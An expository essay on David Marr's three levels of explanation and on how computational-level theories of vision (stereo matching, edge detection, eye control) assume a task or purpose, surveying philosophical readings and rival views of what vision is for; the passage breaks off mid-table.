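# Marr's computational level and the purposes it assumes

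## Marr's three levels of explanation

David Marr (1945–1980) was an English mathematician and neuroscientist who studied how the brain uses the light reaching the eyes to work out what is in front of them. He is remembered at least as much for his view of how to explain systems that process information. Marr held that a scientist must find out what such a system computes and why, what steps it follows, and how its physical parts carry out those steps. He thought the first of these mattered most. To explain why a computation suits a part of the brain, though, a scientist must first assume what that part is for. This assumption matters to neuroscientists who use Marr's method and to anyone who hopes to learn what people want by modelling their brains.

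Marr died of leukemia at thirty-five. According to The New York Review of Books, his illness forced him to write his book *Vision* a few years earlier than he had planned, and it appeared in 1982, after his death. Its opening chapter, *The Philosophy and the Approach*, describes how he lost faith in the neuroscience of his youth. Physiologists of the 1950s and 1960s had learned to record the electrical activity of single neurons. Horace Barlow found cells in the frog's retina that fired most vigorously when he moved a small black disc back and forth. Intact frogs turn towards the same disc, jump and snap at it, and Barlow suggested that the cells were "bug detectors". By 1972 he was arguing that describing what single nerve cells transmit and how they respond to one another is enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system.

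Marr shared the excitement, and in 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. In his theory, each of its 15 million Purkinje cells could learn more than 200 patterns. The theory later disappointed him, even if it was right. An engineer who wanted to program a mechanical arm could learn from it that a large, simple memory would be needed at some point, but not why, or what to put in it. Marr had the same complaint about single-cell recording. Finding the legendary "grandmother cell", which fires only when one's grandmother comes into view, would show that such a cell exists, but not why the brain has one or how to build one from the outputs of simpler cells. Marr's test of understanding was whether we could write the program, and finding a cell that responds to hands had not enabled anyone to program a hand detector.

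By then Marr had moved to the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT, where people were trying to write such programs and finding it much harder than they had expected. Even locating the edges of objects in a photograph was difficult. Texture produces many false edge fragments, while edges that matter to the three-dimensional scene often leave no usable trace in the image's brightness. Some researchers tried one trick after another on pictures and looked at the results. Marr observed that they could not prove any method was best, because nobody had stated precisely what an edge-finding method should achieve.

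In an August 1976 working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr turned this into a general criticism. He argued that neurophysiology and psychophysics (the measurement of what people perceive under controlled conditions) "describe the behavior of cells or of subjects, but do not explain it". He asked what area 17, the main region where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, was actually doing. Physiologists had by then recorded from its cells for well over a decade. He later drew a comparison with bird flight, which nobody can understand by studying only feathers. The structure of feathers makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics.

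Tomaso Poggio, a researcher in Tübingen, had reached a similar view through work on the fly. He and Werner Reichardt had distinguished three levels at which to study its visual system: cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the whole animal. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, recalls long discussions with Marr in the spring of 1976, in which Marr insisted on replacing the level of behaviour with a level of computation. A scientist can describe what a fly does without saying what problem it is solving, whereas a computational analysis starts from the problem. The memo that came out of those discussions, Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), listed four "nearly independent" levels: the nature of the computation, the algorithms, the mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed, and the hardware.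 By the time of *Vision*, Marr had settled on three, with a single level for the physical device.

Marr did not intend his three levels to replace physiology. In the dialogue that closes *Vision* (1982), he agrees with Barlow that nothing else in the head observes what the cells do. But he argues that nobody can understand stereo vision, the perception of depth from two eyes, by thinking about neurons alone.

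### The cash register

Marr explained the levels with a supermarket cash register. At the **computational level**, an investigator states what function the machine computes and why that function suits its task. The *computed function* is a mapping from inputs to outputs, here addition, which maps (3, 4) to 7. The *task* is the job we judge the machine on, here working out what a customer owes.

Why addition, and not multiplication? Marr answered with four rules that we intuitively expect a bill to follow:

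- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with something costs the same as buying the something.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference to the total.
- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference either.
- Buying an item and then returning it for a refund leaves a total expenditure of zero.

Multiplication fails because a $4 item bought with nothing else would cost 4 × 0, or $0. Addition satisfies all four rules, and Marr wrote that, by a mathematical theorem, these rules define addition.

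Strictly speaking, they leave some slack. Imagine a register that cubes each price, sums the cubes and takes the cube root:

$$x * y = \sqrt[3]{x^3 + y^3}$$

This operation also obeys all four rules, yet a register using it would charge about $4.50 for a $3 item and a $4 item together. Adding a fifth rule excludes it, for example that *n* items at one cent each must cost *n* cents. Given the rule about piles, combining prices of *m* cents and *n* cents must then give the same total as *m* + *n* one-cent items, which is ordinary addition for any prices in whole cents. Marr's argument still holds with this rule added. But all five rules come from what shoppers and shopkeepers regard as a fair bill, and nobody could discover them by taking the register apart.

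At the **algorithmic level** the investigator says how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and which steps lead from one to the other. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, as 100101 in binary, or as XXXVII. Each notation makes some things easy and others hard. A power of ten is obvious in Arabic numerals, a power of two is obvious in binary, and multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. With Arabic numerals, the usual procedure for addition starts from the right and carries. To add 37 and 25, one adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes the 2 and carries the 1, then adds 3, 2 and the carried 1 to get 6, which gives 62. A child who starts at thirty-seven and counts up twenty-five on her fingers also gets 62, so she computes the same function by a different algorithm.

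The **implementational level** covers how those representations and steps are physically realised, by gears in an old register and chips in a new one. The same algorithm can also be realised in different physical systems. A child who adds on paper from right to left, carrying as she goes, may be following the same algorithm as the register's transistors. Marr's more extravagant example was a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It plays tic-tac-toe using a more or less standard algorithm that cannot lose and that many people have also programmed on ordinary computers.

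Philosophers call this freedom *multiple realizability*. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines it as the possibility of realising a theory at one level in more than one way at the level below. Marr's example in the working paper was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will compute it with the Fast Fourier Transform, a serial procedure, while an engineer with a laser and photographic plates will use an optical method that works on the whole image in parallel. In their research on stereo vision, Marr and Poggio devised two algorithms for matching the left eye's image to the right eye's, both based on the same computational theory. Evidence from human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use the first and uses something roughly like the second.

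The levels constrain one another a little. A conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates, whereas in a brain, by Marr's figure, connections outnumber nerve cells by about ten thousand to one. Brains can form connections easily, which favours algorithms that do many things at once. Marr still thought the levels were independent enough to be studied largely in their own terms. He advised starting at the top level, because an algorithm is easier to understand if you already know what problem it solves.

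### The purpose of a register and the purpose of a circuit

That advice is easy to follow with a cash register. Marr never had to argue that the machine is for totalling bills, because people designed it for that and shops buy it for that. Anyone in doubt could ask the manufacturer. But evolution and learning shaped the visual cortex, so there is no designer or specification to consult about what one of its circuits is for.

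A *goal attribution* is a claim that a system or one of its parts has a certain task or purpose. Neuroscientists made such claims long before Marr. Barlow, for example, needed the frog's feeding behaviour as well as the electrical recording to arrive at his "bug detector". In *Marr's Approach to Vision*, Poggio (1981) remarked that most physiologists and psychophysicists had brought to their problems personal "prejudices about the goal of the system", which were perhaps useful but never fully explicit or rigorous. Marr wanted researchers to state these assumptions and argue for them. His own was that vision serves to produce a useful description of the world from images, though there are competing views of its purpose.

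An investigator with no designer to consult needs another way to check what a system's goal is. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, discuss a pocket calculator whose symbols we do not understand well. Nick Chater and colleagues had used this example to defend Marr's advice, since we are much more likely to work out the calculator's algorithms once we realise that it adds. Bechtel and Shagrir accept this but ask how we are supposed to realise that it adds. Commentators disagree about what exactly belongs to the computational level, but on their reading Marr's answer was to look for cues in the system's environment. They think he was too optimistic about how often such cues are apparent. Zednik, in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, likewise concludes that looking only at the system cannot reveal why it does what it does.

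Neuroscientists today often state a goal attribution mathematically, as an *objective function*, which is a quantity that a system is said to maximise or minimise. An objective function to be minimised is usually called a loss function. For example, if a driver compares the possible routes to work and picks the one that will take the fewest minutes, her objective function is travel time. This differs from the function she computes, which maps the day's traffic to a choice of route. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers who apply Marr's levels to artificial neural networks place the objective function at the top, computational level, where they describe a network as, for instance, maximising its cumulative reward.

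A neighbour who watches the driver leave each morning might have trouble telling what her objective is. If the quickest road always burns the least fuel, a driver who cares only about time and one who cares only about fuel will make the same choices. This is a case of *underdetermination*, in which the same evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits four baskets containing both fruits: one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, three oranges and four apples, or four oranges and two apples. Checking the total again would not show which basket was bought, but counting the fruit would, because the baskets hold nine, eight, seven and six pieces respectively. Whether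 underdetermination is temporary or permanent therefore depends on what other evidence we can collect.

An investigator who wants to get from a brain to its purposes has to make two inferences. She must infer which function the brain's cells, connections and voltages compute, and then what computing that function is for. Both steps could be difficult, since the physical mechanism may not determine the function, and the function may not determine the purpose. An adding machine, for example, does the same addition whether it is totaling prices in a shop or votes at a polling station.

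## What a computational theory claims

An investigator can't tell from an adding machine's arithmetic alone whether it is counting votes or totalling prices. Marr's computational level allows for this because it covers "what the device does and why". The *what* is the computed function, stated mathematically, and the *why* is an argument that this function suits the task. In Marr's cash register example, the argument rests on what shoppers regard as a fair bill. For vision, it rests on facts about the physical world, such as that a speck of paint cannot be in two places at once.

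Marr called such facts physical constraints. Shagrir and Bechtel (2014), in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, prefer *contextual constraints*, to avoid confusion with the physical parts of the brain. A contextual constraint is a fact about the environment that makes a computed function succeed at a task. This definition takes the task as given, as do Marr's own theories of stereo vision and edge detection.

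### Matching the images in the two eyes

A finger close to your nose appears in noticeably different places to your left and right eyes, while a distant tree appears in nearly the same place to both. Vision scientists call this difference in position *disparity*, and the brain uses it to estimate how far away things are. To measure disparity, a visual system must pick out a spot on a surface in one eye's image, find the same spot in the other eye's image (the hard part), and compare the two positions.

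Marr illustrated the difficulty with four identical dots, labelled here L1 to L4 from left to right in the left eye's image and R1 to R4 in the right eye's. Any dot in one image could match any dot in the other, which gives 16 possible pairings. People see a row of four dots at the same distance, which corresponds to pairing L1 with R1, L2 with R2, L3 with R3 and L4 with R4. These four pairings are correct and the other 12 are "false targets". But pairing L1 with R4, L2 with R3, L3 with R2 and L4 with R1 also uses every dot exactly once. It would place the dots in a line receding from the viewer. People never see this arrangement, although it is consistent with both images.

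Why should the row be the right answer? Marr began with two facts about matter:

- A given point on a physical surface has only one position in space at any one time.
- Matter is cohesive and forms separate objects, whose surfaces are generally smooth compared with their distance from the viewer.

The fact about position justifies a condition Marr called *uniqueness*, which says that an item in one image pairs with no more than one item in the other. Rare exceptions occur when two marks line up for one eye but the other eye sees them separately. The fact about cohesion justifies *continuity*, which says that disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere, because distance changes abruptly only at the boundaries of objects, which take up a small fraction of an image. Marr also required that two items pair only if the same physical mark could have produced both, but identical dots always meet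 this condition.

With four dots, uniqueness still allows 24 ways to pair them all. If disparity is the right dot's number minus the left dot's, L1 with R1 has a disparity of 0 and L1 with R4 has a disparity of 3. The receding line then has disparities of 3, 1, −1 and −3, changing by two places from each dot to the next. The row has a disparity of 0 throughout and is the only one of the 24 arrangements with constant disparity.

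Marr needed to show that the conditions were also strong enough for images with many more marks. He imagined a white surface sprinkled with black dots, which fill a fraction ν of the positions in each image. At the correct disparity, every dot lines up with its match, so a fraction ν of all positions match. At a wrong disparity, dots line up only by chance, and the fraction falls to ν². If dots fill 2% of a patch with 10,000 positions, the correct disparity yields about 200 matches and each wrong one about 4. If disparity stays roughly constant over patches large enough to reveal this difference, the conditions select a single pairing, the physically correct one. Marr wrote that establishing this "is precisely what I mean by the computational theory of a process".

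He thought that several earlier models of stereo vision had gone wrong because they lacked such an argument. For example, a network that Dev published in 1975 allowed only one match in each direction out from the viewer, which would be right only if we never saw more than one surface in the same direction. But someone who looks into a shallow lake sees both the surface of the water and the bottom, though each visible mark lies on only one of them.

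Shagrir and Bechtel imagine a world where the facts about matter are different, and objects have spiky surfaces whose disparity changes sharply almost everywhere. A visual system in that world would fail even if its neurons and algorithm were exactly like ours. It might find no pairing that satisfied continuity, and if it did find one, there would be no reason to expect the paired dots to come from the same spot.

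The word "correct" brings a purpose into this theory. A correct pairing is one whose two members come from the same place on a surface. Marr had adopted that standard before he mentioned any facts about matter, and those facts do not imply it. If a circuit's job were to set the size of the pupils, it would need a rough measure of the light reaching the eyes, and pairing dots would not help, even in our world of smooth and solid objects.

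### From changes in brightness to edges

Marr developed his theory of edge detection with Ellen Hildreth. It starts from a formula:

$$\nabla^2 G * I$$

Here *I* is the image, a brightness value for each point. *G* is a Gaussian, the familiar bell-shaped curve, in two dimensions. The star stands for convolution, which in this case replaces the brightness at each point with a weighted average over its surroundings, with nearby points counting most. *G* ∗ *I* is therefore a blurred copy of the image, and a wider Gaussian blurs it more. The symbol ∇² stands for the Laplacian,

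$$\nabla^2 = \frac{\partial^2}{\partial x^2} + \frac{\partial^2}{\partial y^2}$$

which measures how quickly the slope of the brightness is itself changing, without favouring any direction. Blurring the image and then applying the Laplacian gives the same result as applying a single combined filter, ∇²*G*.

For example, suppose that after blurring, a row of pixels has brightness values 10, 10, 12, 18, 20, 20. The differences between neighboring pixels are 0, 2, 6, 2, 0, and the differences between those are 2, 4, −4, −2. This last series passes from positive to negative where the brightness rises fastest, from 12 to 18. Marr called such a place a *zero-crossing*.

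Marr gave mathematical reasons for both parts of the filter. A Gaussian is the blurring filter least likely to introduce changes that were absent from the original image. The Laplacian is the lowest-order operator that treats all orientations alike, so the system does not have to search for changes at each orientation separately. He also proposed that the retina's X cells carry the filtered image. He found good qualitative agreement between published recordings and the predicted responses to an edge, a thin bar and a wide bar.

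Marr at first avoided the word "edge" when explaining what the retina helps to detect, because it suggests a real physical boundary, and a zero-crossing is only a place where a filter's output changes sign. He wrote that "we have no right to call these edges" unless we can say why.

His justification again relied on facts about the world. Brightness changes across an image because the illumination changes, as at a shadow, because a surface changes its distance or orientation, or because one surface reflects more light than another. Each of these happens at a particular place, such as a crease, scratch, contour or shadow. Very little in the visual world resembles overlapping waves spread across a whole region. A real change should therefore produce zero-crossings at the same place in filters of several sizes. Marr assumed that when zero-crossings from two or more independent filters of neighbouring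 sizes agree in position and orientation, they mark a single physical change. If the visual world were made of overlapping waves, the formula would still produce zero-crossings, but we would have no such reason to treat them as signs of anything in particular.

Even in our world, the argument lets us conclude only that something physical changes at a certain place, not that an object has a boundary there. The change might be the outline of a dog or of the dog's shadow on the pavement. Marking the shadow is correct if the system's task is to locate physical changes of any kind, but it is an error if the task is to locate the boundaries of objects. We must therefore decide which task the system has before we can count its errors.

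### If the task is T

Bechtel and Shagrir find the same pattern of explanation in a brainstem network that helps control the eyes. Its inputs encode the eye's velocity and its outputs encode the eye's position. An eye that turns at 20 degrees per second for a tenth of a second ends up 2 degrees from where it started. In general, position is velocity accumulated over time, or the integral of velocity. A network that integrates its inputs will therefore move the eye to the right place, whereas one that factorised them would not.

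All three explanations fit one conditional: *given task T and world W, a system that computes f succeeds*.

| | Task T | World W | Computed function f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereo matching | Pair items that come from the same place on a surface | A point has one position, and surfaces are mostly smooth | A pairing that satisfies uniqueness and continuity |
| Edge detection | Locate physical changes in the scene | Such changes happen at particular places | Zero-crossings of ∇²*G* ∗ *I* that agree across filter sizes |
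| Eye control | Bring the eye to the right position | Position is velocity accumulated over time | Integration |

The *why* of a computational theory is an argument for this conditional. Marr uses facts about matter and a calculation with black dots to show that if the task is to pair items from the same place, a pairing that satisfies uniqueness and continuity will do it. His argument would hold even if no animal had ever had two eyes.

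To explain a brain, an investigator must also claim that the brain computes *f*, that it operates in *W*, and that *T* is its task. Physiologists and psychologists can test whether the brain computes *f*, but not everyone who cites Marr makes this claim in full. Bayesian models describe how a rational agent should revise its beliefs in the light of new data. According to Bechtel and Shagrir, scientists who build them specify the function that a brain *should* compute and assume that the real brain approximates it. Researchers can also check *W* by measuring how smooth the surfaces around us are. Poggio thought that general knowledge of the physical world was enough for this, but Shagrir and Bechtel reply that finding out which facts about the environment matter often takes experiments.

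The remaining claim is that the system's goal is *T*. The argument for the conditional cannot establish this, because it is part of the "if". The system's success at *T* is some evidence for it, since a function that is good at a difficult job may well be there to do that job. But the same function can be good for several jobs, and there are rival explanations of why the retina filters images as it does.

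Marr came close to saying this. In the dialogue that ends *Vision*, he says that whether an account of what the retina does seems adequate "depends on your point of view". The retina also converts light into neural signals and handles a huge range of brightness, among other things. Marr chose ∇²*G* ∗ *I* as his account because he took, as he put it, an unashamedly information-processing point of view. But he also says in the dialogue that the computational theory of a process is "determined solely by the information-processing task to be solved". If both remarks are right, everything at the computational level depends on a choice of task that the theory does not justify.

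### Four readings of the computational level

Philosophers disagree about how much of this reasoning belongs to the computational level. On the most common reading, the level is only a statement of the task. Shagrir and Bechtel quote William Ramsey, who describes it as specifying "the cognitive task that we are attempting to explain" and leaves the explaining to the algorithmic level. Daniel Dennett, who reads Marr similarly, thought "computational" a misleading name for it. This reading has some support in the text, since Marr's summary of the level begins with the words "What is the goal of the computation".

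Shagrir and Bechtel object that this makes the computational level trivial. Physiologists knew that cells in the visual cortex respond to oriented lines long before Marr proposed any computational theory. Saying that the early visual system detects edges leaves out Laplacians and the reason changes in brightness should have anything to do with the boundaries of things. Shagrir and Bechtel agree that edge detection is what needs explaining, and that specifying such a task can take long research, but they think Marr did most of his work at this level after the task had been specified. If Ramsey is right, the computational level contains *T* and no argument for it. Steven Horst, another philosopher who reads Marr this way, writes of the task "a system was designed to perform", which would answer the question for a cash register but not for a visual cortex.

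Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver are new mechanists, philosophers of science who think that we explain a capacity by describing the parts that produce it and how those parts work together. They read Marr's computational theories as sketches of mechanisms, or incomplete descriptions of this kind. If we know that the brain pairs items under the constraints of uniqueness and continuity, we can rule out many circuits, and neuroscientists can fill in the rest later. In *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, Piccinini compares the computational level to the statement that the lungs exchange oxygen for carbon dioxide, which specifies a function but not how the organ performs it. He also denies that the algorithmic and implementational levels can be neatly separated, because the steps a system can follow depend on its components.

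Shagrir and Bechtel accept that the computed function narrows down the possible mechanisms. But they object that Marr looked outside the head at the computational level, and that a fact about the smoothness of surfaces is not a rough description of any part of the brain. Basileios Kroustallis similarly argued, in a comment on Piccinini's essay, that Marr went well beyond specifying inputs and outputs, because he tried to prove that his external constraints were necessary and sufficient for the process he was studying.

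If the computational level is a functional specification, it includes *T*, as it does for the lungs. That leaves open what makes something a mechanism's task. *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* distinguishes two conceptions. On one, a task is just what a mechanism does, or perhaps what it has the function of doing. On the other, we can specify a task independently of any mechanism. If a circuit's task is whatever it does, the conditional is empty, because even a damaged circuit does what it does. If its task is what it has the function of doing, we need an account of how brain circuits come to have functions. And if the task is independent of the mechanism, we can't determine it from details about the mechanism, however many we have.

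Frances Egan has argued for a purely mathematical reading. In papers from the 1990s, which Shagrir and Bechtel quote, she took the computational level to specify the mathematical function that a system computes. She can point to Marr's remark that ∇²*G* ∗ *I* is "a precise specification of what the retina does". The mathematics of the filter is not essentially about light. Egan calls the claim that its inputs represent light intensities a *gloss*, an informal description that connects the mathematics with the abilities we wanted to understand. Unlike Ramsey, she thinks that a theory at this level explains something, because the visual system detects edges *by* computing this function.

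Shagrir and Bechtel think that Egan describes the *what* accurately but neglects the *why*. The formula explains edge detection only if sign changes in the filtered image are connected to the edges of things, and the formula doesn't imply that they are. They therefore read the computational level as a mathematical function together with its fit to the environment, which agrees with Marr's description of the *why* as "the other half of this level of explanation". They propose that the fit consists in the same mathematical relation holding inside the brain and outside it. For example, integration relates the inputs of the eye-control network to its outputs, and it also relates the velocity of an eye to its position. Researchers worked out what the network computes because they had found that it turned velocity signals into position signals, and they already knew how velocity and position are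 related. Bechtel and Shagrir acknowledge that Marr never explicitly discusses such a match, so this part of their reading goes beyond his text.

New mechanists object to both readings because they hold that a model explains a capacity only to the extent that it reveals the mechanism. Shagrir and Bechtel answer that computational and mechanistic explanations complement each other. We could trace every signal from the retina to the cortex and still not know why this wiring has to do with edges rather than, say, colour.

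More recently, Egan has moved closer to Shagrir and Bechtel, or at least has said more about the environment. In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* (2017), she writes that the theorist explains how computing a function amounts to exercising a capacity in the system's *normal environment*. In her Brains Blog precis of her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, she says that a complete computational theory has an "ecological component". This component, which is very nearly Marr's *why*, consists of general facts about the organism's surroundings that explain why computing the function is enough for success there.

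Philosophers still disagree about whether we can identify the function without considering what the system's states represent. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir points out that the same electronic gate computes OR if a high voltage stands for "true" and AND if a low voltage does. If what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes, then the mathematics depends on the gloss as much as the rest of the description does.

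Neither side derives *T*. In Shagrir's earlier *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* (2010), the *why* is meant to show that a function is appropriate "for a given visual task". Shagrir and Bechtel do sometimes write as though the environment sets the task, although they add that researchers often revise their account of a task after studying the mechanism. In one of their examples, physiologists spent about a century trying to explain animal heat, and gave up around 1930 when they realised that heat is a waste product. They turned instead to ATP, the molecule in which cells store usable energy. They could not have reached this conclusion from more accurate measurements of heat or from facts about the environment alone, because they also had to assume that animals need energy to do work. Facts about the environment don't determine the task in vision either, since mushrooms live among the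 same smooth, solid surfaces as we do but have no use for stereo vision.

Egan is the most explicit that *T* comes before the theory. A reader of her summary asked how a theorist could choose the relevant facts about the environment without already interpreting what the system is doing. Egan replied that the theorist begins with a capacity that the organism plainly has and that the theorist wants to explain. She agreed that, before any theorising, we describe this capacity in terms of what the organism knows or sees, but she does not think it follows that the explanation must use such terms. She may be right, but the theorist then brings the task to the theory.

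Egan's example is a frog that catches flies. The same state in the frog's brain correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things. She says a theorist may interpret the state as meaning any of the three, depending on whether the goal is to explain the frog's place in its environment, its survival, or how its prey-catching mechanism works. Barlow's frogs made a mistake when they snapped at his black disc if the state means "fly", but not if it means "small dark moving thing".

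## Rival answers to what vision is for

In the dialogue that ends *Vision*, Marr says that a frog really detects only "small, moving, black spots of about the right size", not flies. He thought that human vision, by contrast, tells us what is really there. Other researchers think that vision serves to guide action, or that natural selection has tuned it to whatever helps an animal to reproduce. These answers lead to different computational theories because each implies that the visual system computes different things.

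### True descriptions for people, triggers for flies

Marr's general definition of vision, as a process that turns images into a useful description, would suit almost any animal because it doesn't specify what is useful. Hoffman and Singh (2012), in *Computational evolutionary perception*, collect the passages in which Marr was more specific about people. He wrote that human vision tells us about shape, space and spatial arrangement, as well as illumination, motion and how much light each surface reflects, and that it usually "delivers a true description of what is there". He allowed for occasional illusions, such as a straight stick that looks bent where it enters water because evolution has equipped us to cope with changing light but not with refraction.

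Marr based his view partly on the work of the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington, who studied patients with damage to the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the brain. In *Vision* he describes a talk she gave about them. Patients with damage on the right could recognise a bucket from the side and knew its use, but when they saw it from above they denied that it could be a bucket. Patients with damage on the left often had no language, so they could not name an object or explain its use, but they could still convey that they had perceived its shape correctly, even from an unusual angle. According to The New York Review of Books, the talk suggested to Marr that the brain stores information about an object's shape and its use separately. Most researchers at the time believed that seeing required enormous amounts of previously acquired knowledge.

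Here evidence about the physical brain helped shape Marr's view of what vision is for. The patients show that a brain can work out shapes without knowing what things are for. But to conclude that working out shapes is the main purpose of human vision, Marr also had to assume that vision's job is whatever it can do without the rest of the mind. The same reasoning would give the wrong purpose for an engine, since an engine can still run after a mechanic disconnects the wheels.

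Marr's other argument was from evolution. He saw a "gradual movement" in visual systems towards representing more objective aspects of the world. He said little about why this should happen, except that "the payoff is more flexibility" and that it requires a larger brain and more time. An animal that knows the shape and position of a branch can climb it, break it off or duck under it.

Marr's account of the housefly was very different. Reichardt and Poggio had found that a few separate computations supply just the information a fly needs to control its flight. One of them measures how fast the visual field is expanding and makes the fly land if the rate is high. The rate depends on the fly's speed divided by its distance from the surface. A fly one metre from a wall moving at one metre per second gets the same signal as a fly two metres away moving at two metres per second. Both will hit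 the wall in one second, and neither needs to know its distance. Other computations track the direction and velocity of blobs of a certain apparent size, which is how a fly chases its mate.

Marr thought it extremely unlikely that the fly had any "true conception of a surface". It had "just a few triggers" and some measurements centred on itself. It sometimes wasted energy chasing a falling leaf, or an elephant far enough away to look the size of a fly. He explained this simplicity by saying that the information was enough for the fly to survive, and that more objective descriptions would take much more computation.

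Marr judged the fly's vision by whether it kept the fly alive, and human vision by whether it represented the world accurately. Flies and people live among the same surfaces, so the difference comes from his view of what each animal needs to do. He defended that view much more briefly than his theories of stereo vision and edge detection.

### Vision as a guide to action

The American psychologist James Gibson thought that people's vision also serves action. *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* recounts that Marr found only two existing theories at the computational level, Noam Chomsky's theory of linguistic competence and Gibson's theory of perception. Marr agreed with Gibson that a theory should explain what vision is for, but disagreed with him about the answer.

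Gibson held that we perceive *affordances*, the possibilities for action that our surroundings offer us. A knee-high wall affords sitting to an adult and climbing to a toddler. As *Information Is Where You Find It* presents his position, the function of vision is to keep perceivers in contact with the properties of their surroundings that matter for behaviour, not to reconstruct an accurate description of the physical world. This requires the light reaching the eye to carry enough information to specify each property that an animal can perceive. For example, the expansion of a fly's visual field specifies when the fly will hit a wall. The gannet, a seabird that dives for fish, folds its wings before it hits the water. *A moving observer in a three-dimensional world* gives this as an example of an action that visual information could control without any three-dimensional representation. But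 it adds that animals also retrieve objects that are out of view, which evidently requires some kind of representation.

Gibson also thought the usual approach was circular, because it explained our knowledge of the world by supposing that we already had some. This objection seems weak against Marr. A visual system can rely on surfaces being smooth without knowing that they are, just as a boat relies on the density of water without knowing it.

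Gibson believed that we see affordances directly and truly, as Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015) point out in *The interface theory of perception*. An affordance, such as whether a wall is low enough for you to sit on, is a fact about you and the wall. Gibson and Marr differed over which facts vision should deliver, and in what order. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in computational accounts like Marr's, the system identifies anything resembling an affordance only at a late stage, when it draws on its knowledge of particular objects.

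In the late 1980s, computer scientists had a similar argument about machine vision. Ruzena Bajcsy, Dana Ballard and Yiannis Aloimonos were among the leaders of a *purposive* or active school, which held that a machine should extract only what its current task requires. A robot that has to avoid walls may not need to know their colour or the shape of the room. Members of this school criticised the *reconstructive* approach, in which a machine first recovers a description of the whole scene, as unproductive and impractical.

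Tarr and Black (1994), in *A Computational and Evolutionary Perspective on the Role of Representation in Vision*, defended reconstruction. They accepted that the purposive approach suits some machines but thought it insufficient for the wide range of visual tasks that people perform. They also cited progress in recovering optic flow, the pattern of motion across an image, as evidence that reconstruction could give useful and robust results. Their main argument, which is close to Marr's remark about flexibility, is that people who do not know what they will want to do next need to find out what is there.

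The cognitive scientist Edelman (2012), in *Vision, reanimated and reimagined*, takes the purposive side. He argues against Marr and Nishihara's proposal that vision should recover an *object-centred* description, a three-dimensional model of an object's parts in coordinates attached to the object itself. In such a model, the position of a mug's handle is described the same way wherever the viewer stands. Edelman objects that natural scenes do not come divided into objects. He observes that when people mark out which parts of a photograph belong together, each viewer produces a different description.

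Edelman also doubts that such a description would be useful. A list of the position, orientation and reflectance of every surface patch would be as hard to interpret as the original image. Even a list that named every object would not help someone who needed "something to swat a fly with". He concludes that "all vision is purposive" and that it should extract affordances, which depend on the viewer's circumstances, abilities and goals.

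His point about objects is good, but it applies less well to distances and surfaces. Two people who disagree about whether a mug and its handle are one thing or two can still settle how far away the handle is with a tape measure. The fly swatter example may even support Marr's view. Nobody has a stored category for things to swat flies with, so a person looking for one has to consider which things in the room are flat, light and long enough, and a description of shapes would be a good place to start.

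Edelman thought that the purposive school had won in engineering. He wrote that none of the computer vision methods that worked in 2012 reconstructed a scene before recognising what was in it. This is weaker evidence about brains, because engineers chose the tasks for those methods.

### Evolutionary games between truth and fitness

If natural selection shaped our eyes, we may be able to find out what kind of vision it would favour. In *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) used simulated evolution to test the common assumption that more accurate (veridical) perception makes an animal fitter. In their simplest game, two agents compete for three territories, each with 1 to 100 units of food. A "truth" agent sees the exact amount in each territory. A "simple" agent sees green if the amount exceeds a threshold and red otherwise, and picks a green territory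 when it can.

Looking closely takes time, so the simple agent chooses first. It also takes energy, so each agent loses some for every bit of information it uses, about 20 bits for the truth agent and 3 for the simple one. Agents that do better leave more offspring. For most thresholds, simple agents drove truth agents to extinction.

The head start explains much of this result. By the paper's formulas, a simple agent with a threshold of 58 collects about 70 units on average against a truth agent, while two truth agents competing with each other collect about 63 each. Simple agents can therefore spread among truth agents even if the model deducts nothing for information. The simple agents' perceptions are also true, though coarse, since every green territory has more food than every red one.

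Mark and colleagues then made the best amount 50 units, with payoffs falling on either side in a bell curve. Many resources are like this, including water and salt. They added an "interface" agent, named after the icons on a computer screen, which help us use the computer without resembling anything inside it. This agent sees one colour for amounts near 50, a second for amounts moderately above or below, and a third for both extremes. A "critical realist" agent also has three colours but has to assign them in order of quantity.

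When information was free, the truth agent did best against every opponent. Against an interface agent, it earned 64.5 points, while an interface agent in the same position earned 61.8. But when 10% of its expected payoff was deducted for information, the truth agent earned only 58.0 points and the interface agent 61.4. The interface agent gained the advantage at a deduction of about 4.3%. This threshold fell to 2.8% with 30 territories, and to 0.5% with 30 resources in each territory. The researchers said that natural selection *can* drive truth to extinction, not that it always does.

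Hoffman and Singh go further. They argue that fitness and truth are different things, and that selection responds only to fitness. They define a fitness function

$$f : W \times O \times S \times A \to \mathbb{R}$$

which gives a number of fitness points for each combination of a state of the world (*W*), an organism (*O*), the organism's own state (*S*) and a kind of action (*A*). A T-bone steak is worth a lot to a hungry tiger looking for food. It is worth nothing to a well-fed tiger looking for a mate, or to a cow in any state. The steak is the same in all three cases.

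They illustrate the consequences with an animal that can see only four colours. Its territories hold between 0 and 100 units of a resource, and fitness is highest at 25 and 75 units and lowest at 0, 50 and 100. A strategy tuned to truth divides the range evenly:

| Amount | Colour under the truth strategy |
|---|---|
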